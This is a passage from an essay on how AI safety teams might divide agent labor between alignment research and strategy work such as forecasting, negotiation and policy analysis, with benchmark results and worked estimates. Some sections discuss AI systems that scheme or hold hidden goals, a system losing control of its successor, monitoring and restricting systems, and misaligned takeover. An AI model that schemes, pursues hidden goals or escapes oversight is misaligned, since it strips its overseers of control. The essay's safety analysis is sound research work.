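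Antitrust law is one problem for such agents. Cotra predicted in 2025 that a pact between companies on safety spending would run into it. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that they had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that American antitrust officials doubt that companies need a special exemption to cooperate on safety. The government's 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks could be a model for sharing technical warnings, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development. Agents could compare ways to draft a legal agreement, though a court or regulator would still have to accept it.

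Better information might change governments' choices more than companies' choices, because governments know less to begin with. Plan A relies on this, imagining AI forecasters that become so reliable that voters and politicians use them to choose policies. Astral Codex Ten, which generally supports the plan, calls this the authors' excuse for assuming that the political will would appear. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* argues that political and social pressures already keep people from reasoning as well as current technology would allow. If so, better forecasting tools may not help much unless something also makes people want to use them.

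### Forethought's three steps

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, makes a more general case for developing such tools. It divides the work of handling the risks into three steps and proposes AI applications for each.

| Step | Examples of AI applications | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the challenges and possible strategies | Forecasting, checking facts | Strategy work |
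| Coordinate on a strategy | Negotiation, checking that parties follow a treaty | Mostly strategy work |
| Implement the strategy | Automated alignment research, information security, detecting dangerous pathogens | Alignment research and other protective work |

Forethought lists automated alignment research among its priorities and does not rank strategy work above it. The order of the steps might suggest that strategy work should come first, since people can't implement a plan they haven't chosen. But Forethought suggests that automating alignment could turn a problem that people couldn't solve in time into one that mainly needs enough compute. It thinks that about 30% of people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already be speeding up useful AI applications, and that more than half eventually should. Those figures cover all three steps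 and describe people, so we can't infer a particular split of compute from them.

Forethought's case for influencing compute allocation is closer to the strategy-first view. As AI takes over research, each project's speed will depend more on how much compute it gets. A project that gets compute a few months earlier could produce a protective technology before the danger it protects against arises. Persuading company leaders and governments to support such projects in advance would be strategy work, but it could easily lead to more compute for alignment research.

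Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two further reasons to build such tools. A team can start making a negotiation tool without anyone's permission, whereas slowing AI requires others to cooperate, because a rival may replace any developer that stops. Negotiation tools also seem unlikely to speed up AI development much, while automating research in one area could make it easier to automate others. Alignment research is an obvious example, since it uses many of the same skills as capability research.

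Private investors may develop a useful tool without a safety team's help, in which case the team would gain only a little time by working on it. Forethought recommends concentrating on applications that the market neglects. A tool for checking compliance with an AI treaty probably qualifies, because only a few governments would buy it. A general forecasting tool has many potential customers, including banks and insurance companies, so safety compute might make less difference there.

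### Coordination that helps the wrong people

Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power. A tool that makes commitments credible can also make threats credible, so groups might race to extort one another. People could also use such tools to commit to a permanent arrangement before they understood it well enough.

Some people already see the proposed agreements between AI companies this way. The lead lawyer in the antitrust case describes them as self-serving deals between powerful companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, says that Amodei's proposals would impose fixed costs that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. These objections may be partly self-interested too, but the leading companies would have obvious opportunities to protect their position if they wrote the agreement.

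Plan A tries to prevent this by requiring companies to publish their research and by letting other companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence would be far more useful than nuclear weapons in a struggle for power within a country, so Americans have a reason to want such a deal apart from the risk of losing control of AI. But spreading the technology also gives more people a chance to misuse it, and the plan depends on inspectors being able to stop them.

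The danger varies a lot between tools. Equipment that lets two rival governments inspect each other's data centres gives both the same information, while a private negotiation system that finds the weaknesses in everyone else's position mainly helps its owner. A team that assigned agents to coordination work would need to decide who could use the results before it knew how powerful they would be, and its usual alignment tests would not help it make that choice.

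## How well AI systems now do forecasting and strategy work

Taking agents off alignment research makes sense only if they can do useful strategy work instead. Forecasting is one part of strategy work that AI systems already do very well. The best of them predict events a few months away about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Forecasts are also the easiest strategy work to check, because people can wait and see what happens. Negotiating positions and policy plans are harder to score.

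### Events a few months away

Since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments between AI systems, which it calls bots, and Pros, people it selects for their record of accurate forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in early 2026 in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by their scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't make the team by being lucky on the shared questions.

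Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and compared the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If an event occurred, the bots' score was

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

For example, if the bots gave 60% to the true outcome and the Pros gave it 70%, the bots scored 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or −15.4. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots typically gave to the true outcome, as a share of the probability the Pros gave.

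| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The forecasting gap between the Pros and the bots nearly closed within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that chance could easily explain the small difference that remained in the summer (p = 0.935). But the best people still outperform any single bot. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

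On 5 September 2026, an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time. The cups are open to people and bots, and hundreds entered this one. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

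The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, though. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such cups to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, a start-up whose bots compete in them. The Pro tournaments are better evidence, and they suggest that the best bots are now roughly as good as the best people, but not better.

### Forecasting without a market to copy

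ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, while the benchmark's other questions come from data series such as share prices, where AI systems benefit from looking up a lot of history.

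Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. The superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas trials have shown that teams do better. Good Judgment also points out in *Not So Fast* that a sports database could settle some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the Institute itself warns that a comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned to collect new forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

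A more important objection is that the AI systems may be copying the current market price, which ForecastBench shows them. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so their parity on these questions may reflect little more than both nearly matching the market.

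Copying would be a serious weakness for strategy work, because the questions a safety team cares about often have no market price. For example, there is no market on whether a rival has secretly built a stronger model than the one it sells. Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters can do more than copy. FutureSearch, another start-up, bets when its AI disagrees with the market, and its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% in about three months when Hindustan Times reported on it. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But people who lose money this way have less reason to publicise it, so a few successes don't show how well a typical system would do.

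### Rare events and distant ones

The Metaculus questions resolve within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions that had resolved by early 2026 were also skewed towards the shortest horizons. Strategy work depends more on rare events, some years away, and good short-term scores are weak evidence of how well a system can forecast those.

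Suppose an agent says that each company has a 3% chance per year of a certain kind of accident, and the true figure is 1%. Researchers check the forecast against 100 independent cases. They should expect about one accident, but a true rate of 3% would produce one or none about 20% of the time. So even 100 cases wouldn't reliably expose a forecast that was three times the true rate. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, there would be no earlier cases to check.

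The best evidence on long-range forecasting is about human forecasters. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on 25-year nuclear forecasts. The score is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to something that happened than to something that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. These scores are high, but many of the questions may have been easy, because borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly. Coefficient Giving reviewed earlier studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found only a few, all with serious limitations.

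AI systems will answer long-range questions even when nobody can score the answers for years. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes to read its sources and answer 7%. It gave sensible reasons, such as the number of viruses that cause colds and the failure of 50 years of vaccine research. But it called the goal a very high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", and anyone who expects AI to transform medical research by 2040 would want a forecast that took this into account.

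That example reflects a wider problem with forecasts that depend on AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. One explanation is that AI abilities tend to improve together, so many wrong forecasts may amount to a single mistake that won't necessarily recur. Another is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly in a field changing this fast. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help much, because it raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

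In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to wait for a safer method, waiting was the better choice if the rival's chance of overtaking was below about 23%. Suppose the true chance is 30%, but an AI forecaster that underestimates AI progress says 15%. The company calculates a risk of 4% + 0.15 × 26%, or 7.9%, from waiting, and decides to wait. The real risk from waiting is 11.8%, compared with 10% from going ahead. The same bias could make the company underestimate how dangerous its own next system will be, which would push it toward going ahead. Domain experts may not be able to correct such errors. In a tournament that began in 2022, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the experts had been no more accurate overall than the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's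 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Negotiation

Cotra expects AI to do best at machine-learning work. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said it might not be good enough at negotiation, policy design, moral philosophy and helping people reason well. It was already much less help with her own work, which consisted of emails, decisions about grants and what she called "weird thinking".

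Forecasting, like strategy work, is very different from machine learning, yet AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. This is probably because forecasts get a clear score. A field's distance from machine learning may therefore matter mainly because more distant fields tend to have worse feedback.

AI systems may be able to learn some parts of negotiation by practicing on exercises that can be scored. In a bargaining exercise, each side has a private sheet that gives it points for each possible outcome. Suppose two agents play companies negotiating the length of a pause and the number of inspections, and the best possible deal is worth 100 points to the two sides together. If the agents reach a deal worth 85 points, they score 85%. They could play this game thousands of times with different sheets. Forethought recommends building benchmarks for negotiation tools and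 notes that clear measurements can make rapid, automatic learning possible, as when AlphaGo improved by playing against itself.

Negotiation exercises give agents a sheet of points, which real negotiators don't have. Officials may not know how much they would give up, may hide it from the other side, and have to defend the deal at home. A good score would show that agents can find compromises between known preferences, but not that they can discover what a government really wants or persuade it to trust the result.

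Forethought suggests that AI tools could help parties negotiate when there are many of them and too little time to explore all the options, or when they can't safely reveal their limits to one another. For example, one company might accept a pause of at most nine months and another might insist on at least six. If each gave its limit to a confidential system, the system could tell them that a deal was possible without revealing either number. But both companies would have to trust the system not to leak the limits or favour one side, and a system with hidden goals might do either. Such tools therefore depend on security and alignment work. Forethought bases its case on what the tools could do, and doesn't describe trials that measured how much they help.

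### Policy analysis

Policy analysis is harder to score. Suppose a government is deciding whether to make AI companies wait 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Officials could compare anonymous memos on the question from AI agents and human analysts, but this task is hard to supervise, and they might choose the most persuasive memo rather than the most accurate one.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem in business by comparing language models with managers and investors on new ventures whose results nobody yet knew. The paper argues that models suit ranking options because they answer the same instructions consistently, although they can also pick up distortions from their training data and from popular narratives. Policy researchers could copy this design by asking agents and analysts to rank proposed laws by their likely effects and then waiting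 for the results. However, those results can take years, and researchers can't observe what would have happened if the government hadn't passed the law.

Forecasting skill might still help with policy if agents can break a policy question into conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, and they did much worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters and expected gradual improvement.

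Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether a policy works. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that serious accidents are more likely in a year when companies sign a safety pact. The pact might be useless, or the companies might have signed it because their systems had already become more dangerous. To tell which, the agent could forecast every combination of the relevant factors and compare cases that differ only in whether the companies sign. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which would be impractical for people to forecast. The most successful bots in a 2025 Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question, so at that rate an agent could forecast them all for about $1,400. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

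The Institute plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game similar to Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and continue the game many times to measure the decision's effects. This might show how much less accurate agents are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, but it wouldn't show whether they understand how governments behave.

### Using AI research to fill the gaps

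Because AI systems' skills are uneven, Cotra proposes having those that are good at AI research train other systems and build better software around them, to produce an AI that is good at moral philosophy, for example. A team that did this would put part of its strategy labor into machine learning instead of memos and forecasts.

In autumn 2025, the five best forecasting bots with scaffolds beat the same model without one by 5 to 11 points per question. Scaffolds are programs that guide a model through research and combine several forecasts. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of progress. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the lead of specialised forecasters over general models at about six months, which would cover half of a one-year crunch time.

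Training and evaluating strategy agents is worthwhile only if it improves the remaining work enough to make up for the time it takes. Suppose a team has 60 strategy agents for six months, or 360 agent-months. If it uses a third of that time for training and evaluation, the other 240 agent-months must become more than 1.5 times as productive for the team to get more done overall. A team that wants forecasts can probably buy access to a system that a start-up has already improved. The team may have more reason to do its own research on improving negotiation and policy analysis, if there are good data to train on.

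The main difficulty in training models to forecast is getting data. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that detailed examples of correct reasoning about the future are hard to obtain, since people find forecasting hard too. Researchers can instead train a model on outcomes. But as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out, a model may remember the outcomes of events from before the end of its training data, and researchers have to wait for the outcomes of later ones. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in accuracy scores when models had to pretend they didn't know the outcomes.

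Researchers test a model's forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by taking a model whose training data end on a known date, giving it only information available soon after that date, and asking about events that have since happened. Start-ups can repeat this on the same questions as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do. The method works well for questions a few months ahead. Testing 10-year forecasts this way would require a capable model that knew nothing about the past decade.

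Adding more AI researchers can't shorten the wait for live results. In a 12-month crunch time, a team could complete at most four successive rounds of learning from questions that take three months to resolve, and only one from questions that take a year. Bargaining exercises and tests on past events don't have this limit. So AI research labor could fill some gaps within weeks, but others would remain however many agents worked on them.

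This kind of strategy work also competes more directly with alignment research, because training a model to negotiate takes GPUs and machine-learning engineers. It might fall under rules meant for capability research. During the waiting period that Anthropic is trying out, for example, someone would have to decide whether teaching a new model to negotiate was safety work or a way to make the next model more capable.

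### What extra compute buys now

A team can use extra compute to get short-term forecasts that are nearly as good as any available. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At $1.40 each, a team could update 1,000 forecasts every week for 13 weeks for about $18,000. Running the 200 agents in the earlier example around the clock for those 13 weeks would cost about $1.7 million in model fees, at $4 an hour per agent, which is what Anthropic's alignment agents cost. Even an ambitious forecasting program would therefore cost only about 1% as much as the agents' labor.

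Putting more resources into each question improves forecasts up to a point. In all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus tested in spring 2026, the version that reasoned for longer did better. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with extra reasoning and 4.6 without. But in the summer, the ten best bots combined did much better than all 274 combined, which scored −12.08 against the Pros. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that news improved models' forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others, where the models relied too much on rumours or recent events.

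It is also unclear how much more accurate forecasts can become. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. On Metaculus, the Pros beat uninformed guesses by 0.13 points, about three times the margin by which prediction markets beat uninformed guesses in sports. Some of the remaining error must come from events that no amount of research could predict.

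The number of useful forecasts depends on how many decisions they could change. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can act on them quickly, a co-founder of Preseen says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic, a British start-up, has worked for the British government and gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop. A safety team might need to agree in advance with its company's leaders on what they would do at different probabilities. A forecast that a rival has a 30% chance of overtaking it is useful to the company in the earlier example because its choice changes at 23%.

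With more compute, AI agents can generate many more options for negotiation and policy. Forethought suggests that agents could compare thousands of possible agreements and estimate what each government or company would think of them. They could also check the parts with clear answers, such as whether a draft contradicts an existing law. But officials would read only a few drafts, and choosing which ones to show them would take judgment that nobody can yet score well.

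A team that still had spare chips could use them to train and test negotiating agents, which could absorb far more compute than forecasting. The supply of examples of real negotiations would limit this work. Forethought recommends that people start recording more of their intermediate work, such as notes and conversations, so that AI systems can learn from it. Diplomats and company lawyers have good reasons to keep such records secret, so the most useful data may be especially hard to get.

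## Which kind of work should come earlier

A rule for dividing labor between alignment research and strategy work doesn't determine which should come first. Suppose a team has 200 agents for a year and wants to put 75% of their labor into alignment and 25% into strategy. It could assign all 200 to strategy for three months and then to alignment for nine, do the nine months of alignment first, or keep 150 on alignment and 50 on strategy all year. Each plan puts 1,800 agent-months into alignment and 600 into strategy. In the product model, where only the totals count, all three plans have the same chance of success.

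The plans stop being equal if the agents improve during the year. Suppose an agent's output doubles every quarter, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 15. If the team does all its strategy work in the first quarter, that work accounts for 25% of the agents' time but only 1/15, or 7%, of their output. If the team does it in the last quarter, it accounts for 53% of their output. Both kinds of work would take less agent time at the end of the year, but the team can't leave both until then. The best order depends on which results people need soonest and which take longest to produce and use.

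### Leaving work for later AI systems

Some AI strategy researchers argue that people should now work mainly on questions whose answers they will need soon. They expect AI will eventually let the world do a hundred times as much strategy research as it does today. They guess this will take about five years, but think it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. Any question that can wait until then would get far more work than people can give it now.

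Suppose returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's law. If people have done 10 units of work on a question and nobody will do any more, the value of the next unit is proportional to 1/10. If AI systems will do another 990 units before anyone needs the answer, the next unit is worth a hundredth as much, because its value is proportional to 1/1,000.

On this argument, people can postpone designing laws for living alongside superintelligent agents, deciding how to share out resources in space, and much of the research on aligning superintelligence. They should work now on how dangerous misaligned systems could be before superintelligence, which checks on power will stop working as AI spreads, and what kinds of research to automate first. Both lists contain alignment research and strategy work, so the argument doesn't support doing all of either kind first. Researchers would still make a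 brief first attempt at the postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait. They would also work on new concepts now, because AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones.

A commenter replied that the later labor may never arrive. The company with the best systems might not use them for this work, the systems might be poor at this kind of thinking, or people might need the answer earlier than they expected. Suppose a project on a distant question is worth 100 if nobody else does the work, and 1 if AI systems later do a hundred times as much. If the two cases are equally likely, the project's expected value is

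0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5

The prospect of later AI labor has halved the distant project's value, so the team should now prefer a project on an urgent question worth 60, but not one worth 40. If the chance that AI systems will do the work is 90%, the distant project is worth only 10.9. The commenter concludes that timing should be one factor in choosing projects and should not rule any out.

The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing labor between two equally important questions, one urgent and one distant. Let x be the work on the urgent question, y the work on the distant one, and p the chance that AI systems will later take over the distant one. Under logarithmic returns, the next unit is worth 1/x on the urgent question and about (1 − p)/y on the distant one, so at the best split

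y = (1 − p) × x

If p is 50%, the distant question gets 33 of every 100 units. If p is 90%, it gets 9.

The disagreement is mostly about how likely AI systems are to do a great deal of work on a question before it becomes pressing. The commenter thinks it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they will, partly because people outside the leading companies may not have the best tools. One of the researchers thinks such confidence is often reasonable. Before the industrial revolution, for example, someone could have safely predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space by the time anyone went to the Moon. The researcher also points out that work on a distant question matters mainly if the AI labor doesn't arrive, so people should design the work for that situation. People might also be able to make the labor arrive sooner, for example by building AI systems that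 are good at strategy.

The value of p varies a lot between tasks. Judging by the 2026 trials, later agents will very probably be able to fix alignment failures that have good benchmarks. It is much less certain that they will be able to work out what a foreign government would accept. A developer also can't save this month's GPU time for next year, so leaving a question for later means giving the agents something else to do now.

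### Work that cannot wait

Some work takes a long time no matter how much labor goes into it. Cotra's example in her 80,000 Hours interview was stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. She suggested that people specialise now in the jobs that AI systems will find hardest during crunch time. Once crunch time begins, she would concentrate on work that produces results quickly, because there may be only about 12 months left. If crunch time lasts 12 months, an 18-month project has to start at least six months before crunch time begins. The monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one to two years to develop, so that work probably has to start early too.

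Agreements have similar delays. Suppose a pact between AI companies takes agents one month to draft, officials four months to negotiate and a legislature six months to approve. If agents become ten times as fast, drafting takes three days, but the whole process only shrinks from eleven months to about ten. A team that waits for better agents until the fourth month of a 12-month crunch time will not get the pact approved before it ends.

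The people who have to approve an agreement also need time to get used to the idea. An agent can write a good explanation of chip inspections in a few minutes, but a senator who has never heard of such inspections may need many conversations before voting for them. Leaders may also be slow to take strategic advice from AI systems, even after it becomes good. Coalitions that form around an idea early could therefore have influence well into the period when AI does most of the research.

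Alignment research has delays of its own. Suppose a method depends on five insights, each of which takes a month to find and test and builds on the one before. A team with six months can get all five if it starts straight away. If it spends the first three months on strategy, it will get only three, however many agents it adds.

But work that has to start early doesn't always need many agents. Ten might be enough to search for the next insight, and another five could revise the draft pact as negotiations continue. The other 185 could do whatever was most useful that month. A team can therefore start the slowest projects of both kinds at once without committing to a particular split.

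### Adding or multiplying human effort

The value of early human work depends on what people will do once AI does most of the research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online essay, describes two simple models. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain amount of research, and people do some of it (H) while AI systems do the rest (M):

progress = H + M

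In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI systems and judge their results, so human understanding determines how much the AI labor achieves:

progress = H × M

Suppose people contribute 10 units before crunch time and AI systems contribute 1,000 during it. In the additive model, doubling the human contribution raises progress from 1,010 to 1,020, or about 1%. In the multiplicative model, it doubles progress.

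If the additive model is right, people should probably leave most alignment research to later systems and work on gaining time for them. The essay suggests that many advocates of a pause implicitly assume this. Most of them accept that a pause can't last forever, so it would solve alignment only if research sped up before it ended. If the multiplicative model is right, people should do alignment research now, even if agents could later repeat all of it in an afternoon, because the experience will help them direct the agents.

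For example, the six researchers described earlier each check two results a day. If a year of practice let each of them check three equally well, the team would check 1,080 results in 60 working days instead of 720. Hiring three more researchers would produce the same gain.

The 2026 trials support a different model for each kind of task. When a computer could score the results, Anthropic's agents did about as well with their own starting ideas as with human ones, which suggests that human understanding multiplied the agents' output very little. On open research questions, agents gave up too early on sensible hypotheses, and an experienced supervisor might have told them to keep going. The multiplicative model therefore probably better describes the research that is hardest to check.

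A commenter on the essay argued that people who want AI systems to solve a particular problem shouldn't spend their time becoming experts in it. They should work on ways of supervising AI, such as monitoring its reasoning or checking its proofs, because these would let people use stronger systems without taking more risk and would help with every other problem too. The essay's writer objected that nobody can measure the risk well enough to say it has stayed the same, and that measuring it would take the fundamental research the commenter wanted to skip. The commenter answered that it would be enough for a company's safety team to be equally worried about both plans. A company could apply that rule, but it relies on the safety team's judgment, which presumably improves with experience of the research.

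The commenter would prioritize three kinds of problem before crunch time. The first is problems that people must solve before they can safely use AI to speed up research. The second is problems that AI will struggle to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual work. The third is problems that a few years of effort could turn into something AI can speed up. This list also mixes alignment research with strategy work.

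The multiplicative model could also apply to strategy. An official who understands how inspections fail could pick a good agreement from a hundred drafts, while one who doesn't might pick whichever reads best. Early strategy work could therefore be worth doing for what it teaches officials, even if agents later write better drafts.

### Deferring to AI systems

Eventually people may want AI systems to take over both kinds of work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the conditions needed for this to go well. It uses "defer" to mean letting AI systems do almost all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, handling dangers from outside the project, and making strategic decisions.

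Redwood's conditions are that the systems are not scheming and that they try to do what people want even on huge, open-ended tasks that nobody can check. They must also be good at solving confusing conceptual problems, anticipating safety failures, and making strategic decisions with little feedback. Redwood thinks a reasonable target is for the systems to match the best human experts on safety research and on managing the overall situation.

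The systems would need strategic judgment because they would have to keep deciding how fast to advance. Suppose a system wants to keep people safe but underestimates how long aligning its successor will take. It could build the successor too early and lose control of it. A system with excellent judgment that was secretly pursuing its own goals would be at least as dangerous. Redwood Research hopes that systems that start out aligned and wise enough will make each generation better aligned and wiser than the last, though it isn't sure how easy that starting point would be to reach.

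Under these conditions, a team's AI systems must be good at forecasting and drafting treaties before the team can defer to them, which takes training and testing. The team doesn't need to produce a large stock of forecasts and draft treaties first. Companies have strong reasons to train AI to write code, but weaker reasons to give it good judgment on questions that take years to resolve. Forecasting could help with testing. For example, researchers could give plenty of resources to a system they had never trained to forecast and see how well it organised the work. They could also ask it to rediscover unpublished conceptual research by humans.

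If AI systems lacked strategic judgment but were otherwise trustworthy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of systems could take over. People can't make up for a system's hidden goals in the same way, which is a reason to do alignment research before training AI systems in strategy. But relying on human decisions would become a serious handicap if competitors' AI systems were making theirs many times faster.

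Which condition is harder to meet depends on the developer. Redwood thinks that, by default, slightly more of the risk would come from systems that weren't aligned, wise or competent enough at difficult tasks than from scheming. If a developer tried hard to reduce the risk and had months to do it, Redwood thinks most of the remaining risk would probably come from scheming. These are one organisation's estimates, but they suggest that a careful developer should spend a larger share of its preparation on detecting and preventing scheming than a careless one.

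Time is another reason to do some strategy work early. Redwood expects testing to be "a huge mess" if a developer has only a few months, because testing depends on human judgment that AI can't speed up much until people can already defer to it. A few years would make testing much easier. But once people defer to the systems and this starts well, Redwood thinks the systems would probably have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over competitors, because they could work very fast and gain more time by negotiating with rivals or sharing alignment methods. If this is right, people should spend most of any time they gain on preparing the systems before deferring to them.

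### A six-month window

How well a simple order works depends on the time available. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matches plans to the political support behind them. Strong international cooperation might provide about ten years for safety work, and action by the American government alone might provide one to three. If only the leading company is willing to slow down, it might have two to nine months.

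As an invented example, suppose a company has six months before a less careful rival overtakes it. A pact would take four months to negotiate and have a 10% chance of succeeding, and success would give the company another 12 months. The chance of finding a good enough alignment method is 15% with two months of research, 40% with six, 65% with 14 and 70% with 18.

The company could do alignment research first and turn to strategy once it trusted its systems. The research would probably take all six months, leaving no time for strategy, and the company's chance of success would be 40%. Even if it finished a month early, officials would not have time to negotiate the pact. Systems that met Redwood's conditions might find a faster way to hold off rivals, but the company would have to rely on this before knowing whether they could.

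If it put strategy first, the company would spend four months on the pact. It would then have 14 months for alignment if the pact succeeded and two if it failed:

0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15% = 20%

The pact would need a 50% chance of success to make this order as good as putting alignment first.

A third plan is to start both at once. Negotiations take four months however many agents help, so the company might need only a tenth of its agents for the pact. Suppose this reduces the chance of finding an alignment method in six months from 40% to 39%. If the pact succeeds, the company has 18 months for alignment, and its overall chance is

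0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 39% = 42%

This beats putting alignment first whenever the pact has more than about a 3% chance. The advantage is small, and it exists because the pact needs time more than agents. If agents couldn't improve the pact's chances at all, the company would do better to leave it to officials and put every agent on alignment.

The alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, a rough draft for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, also combines the two. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company would first prepare, then use increasingly capable systems for safety research while restricting and monitoring them. Once its systems had enough general ability to take over the work, it would pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It would then defer to them, leaving them some of the lead.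 Throughout, but especially before and during the pause, it would also use AI labor to gain time, for example by developing ways to verify international agreements and demonstrating AI's dangers to governments.

The roadmap shows why a company can't postpone all its strategy work until it has an alignment method. Competitors will probably adopt a cheap method, but governments may have to press them to adopt an expensive one, as Irving argued. A company that first approached governments in the final month would be unlikely to get a law in time. The roadmap acknowledges that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome.

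### A ten-year window

In Plan A, the United States and China have to agree to slow down before the ten years begin, so a company can't have those years unless somebody has already done a great deal of strategy work. Once the ten years begin, it makes sense to put most AI labor into alignment, but strategy work has to continue.

Suppose an agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year if nobody maintains it. It then has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. If inspectors and negotiators can reduce the annual chance of collapse to 3%, the agreement has a 74% chance of lasting ten years. Securing the time first and then doing only alignment research would therefore probably mean losing much of the time gained. If everyone did only alignment research for five years before returning to strategy, there would be a 41% chance that the agreement had already collapsed.

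*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how Plan A would limit the damage if the agreement broke down. The parties would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it, for instance with kill switches controlled by the rival country. Such switches would have to be in place from the start, so this strategy work can't wait either.

Alignment research would benefit from a long window in a different way. A team could postpone much of the research on superintelligence until it had systems as good as the best human experts. In the early years, the team could work on methods for checking research and start on theoretical problems that might need many insights, one after another. With a six-month window, it would have to rely on whatever methods and human expertise already existed.

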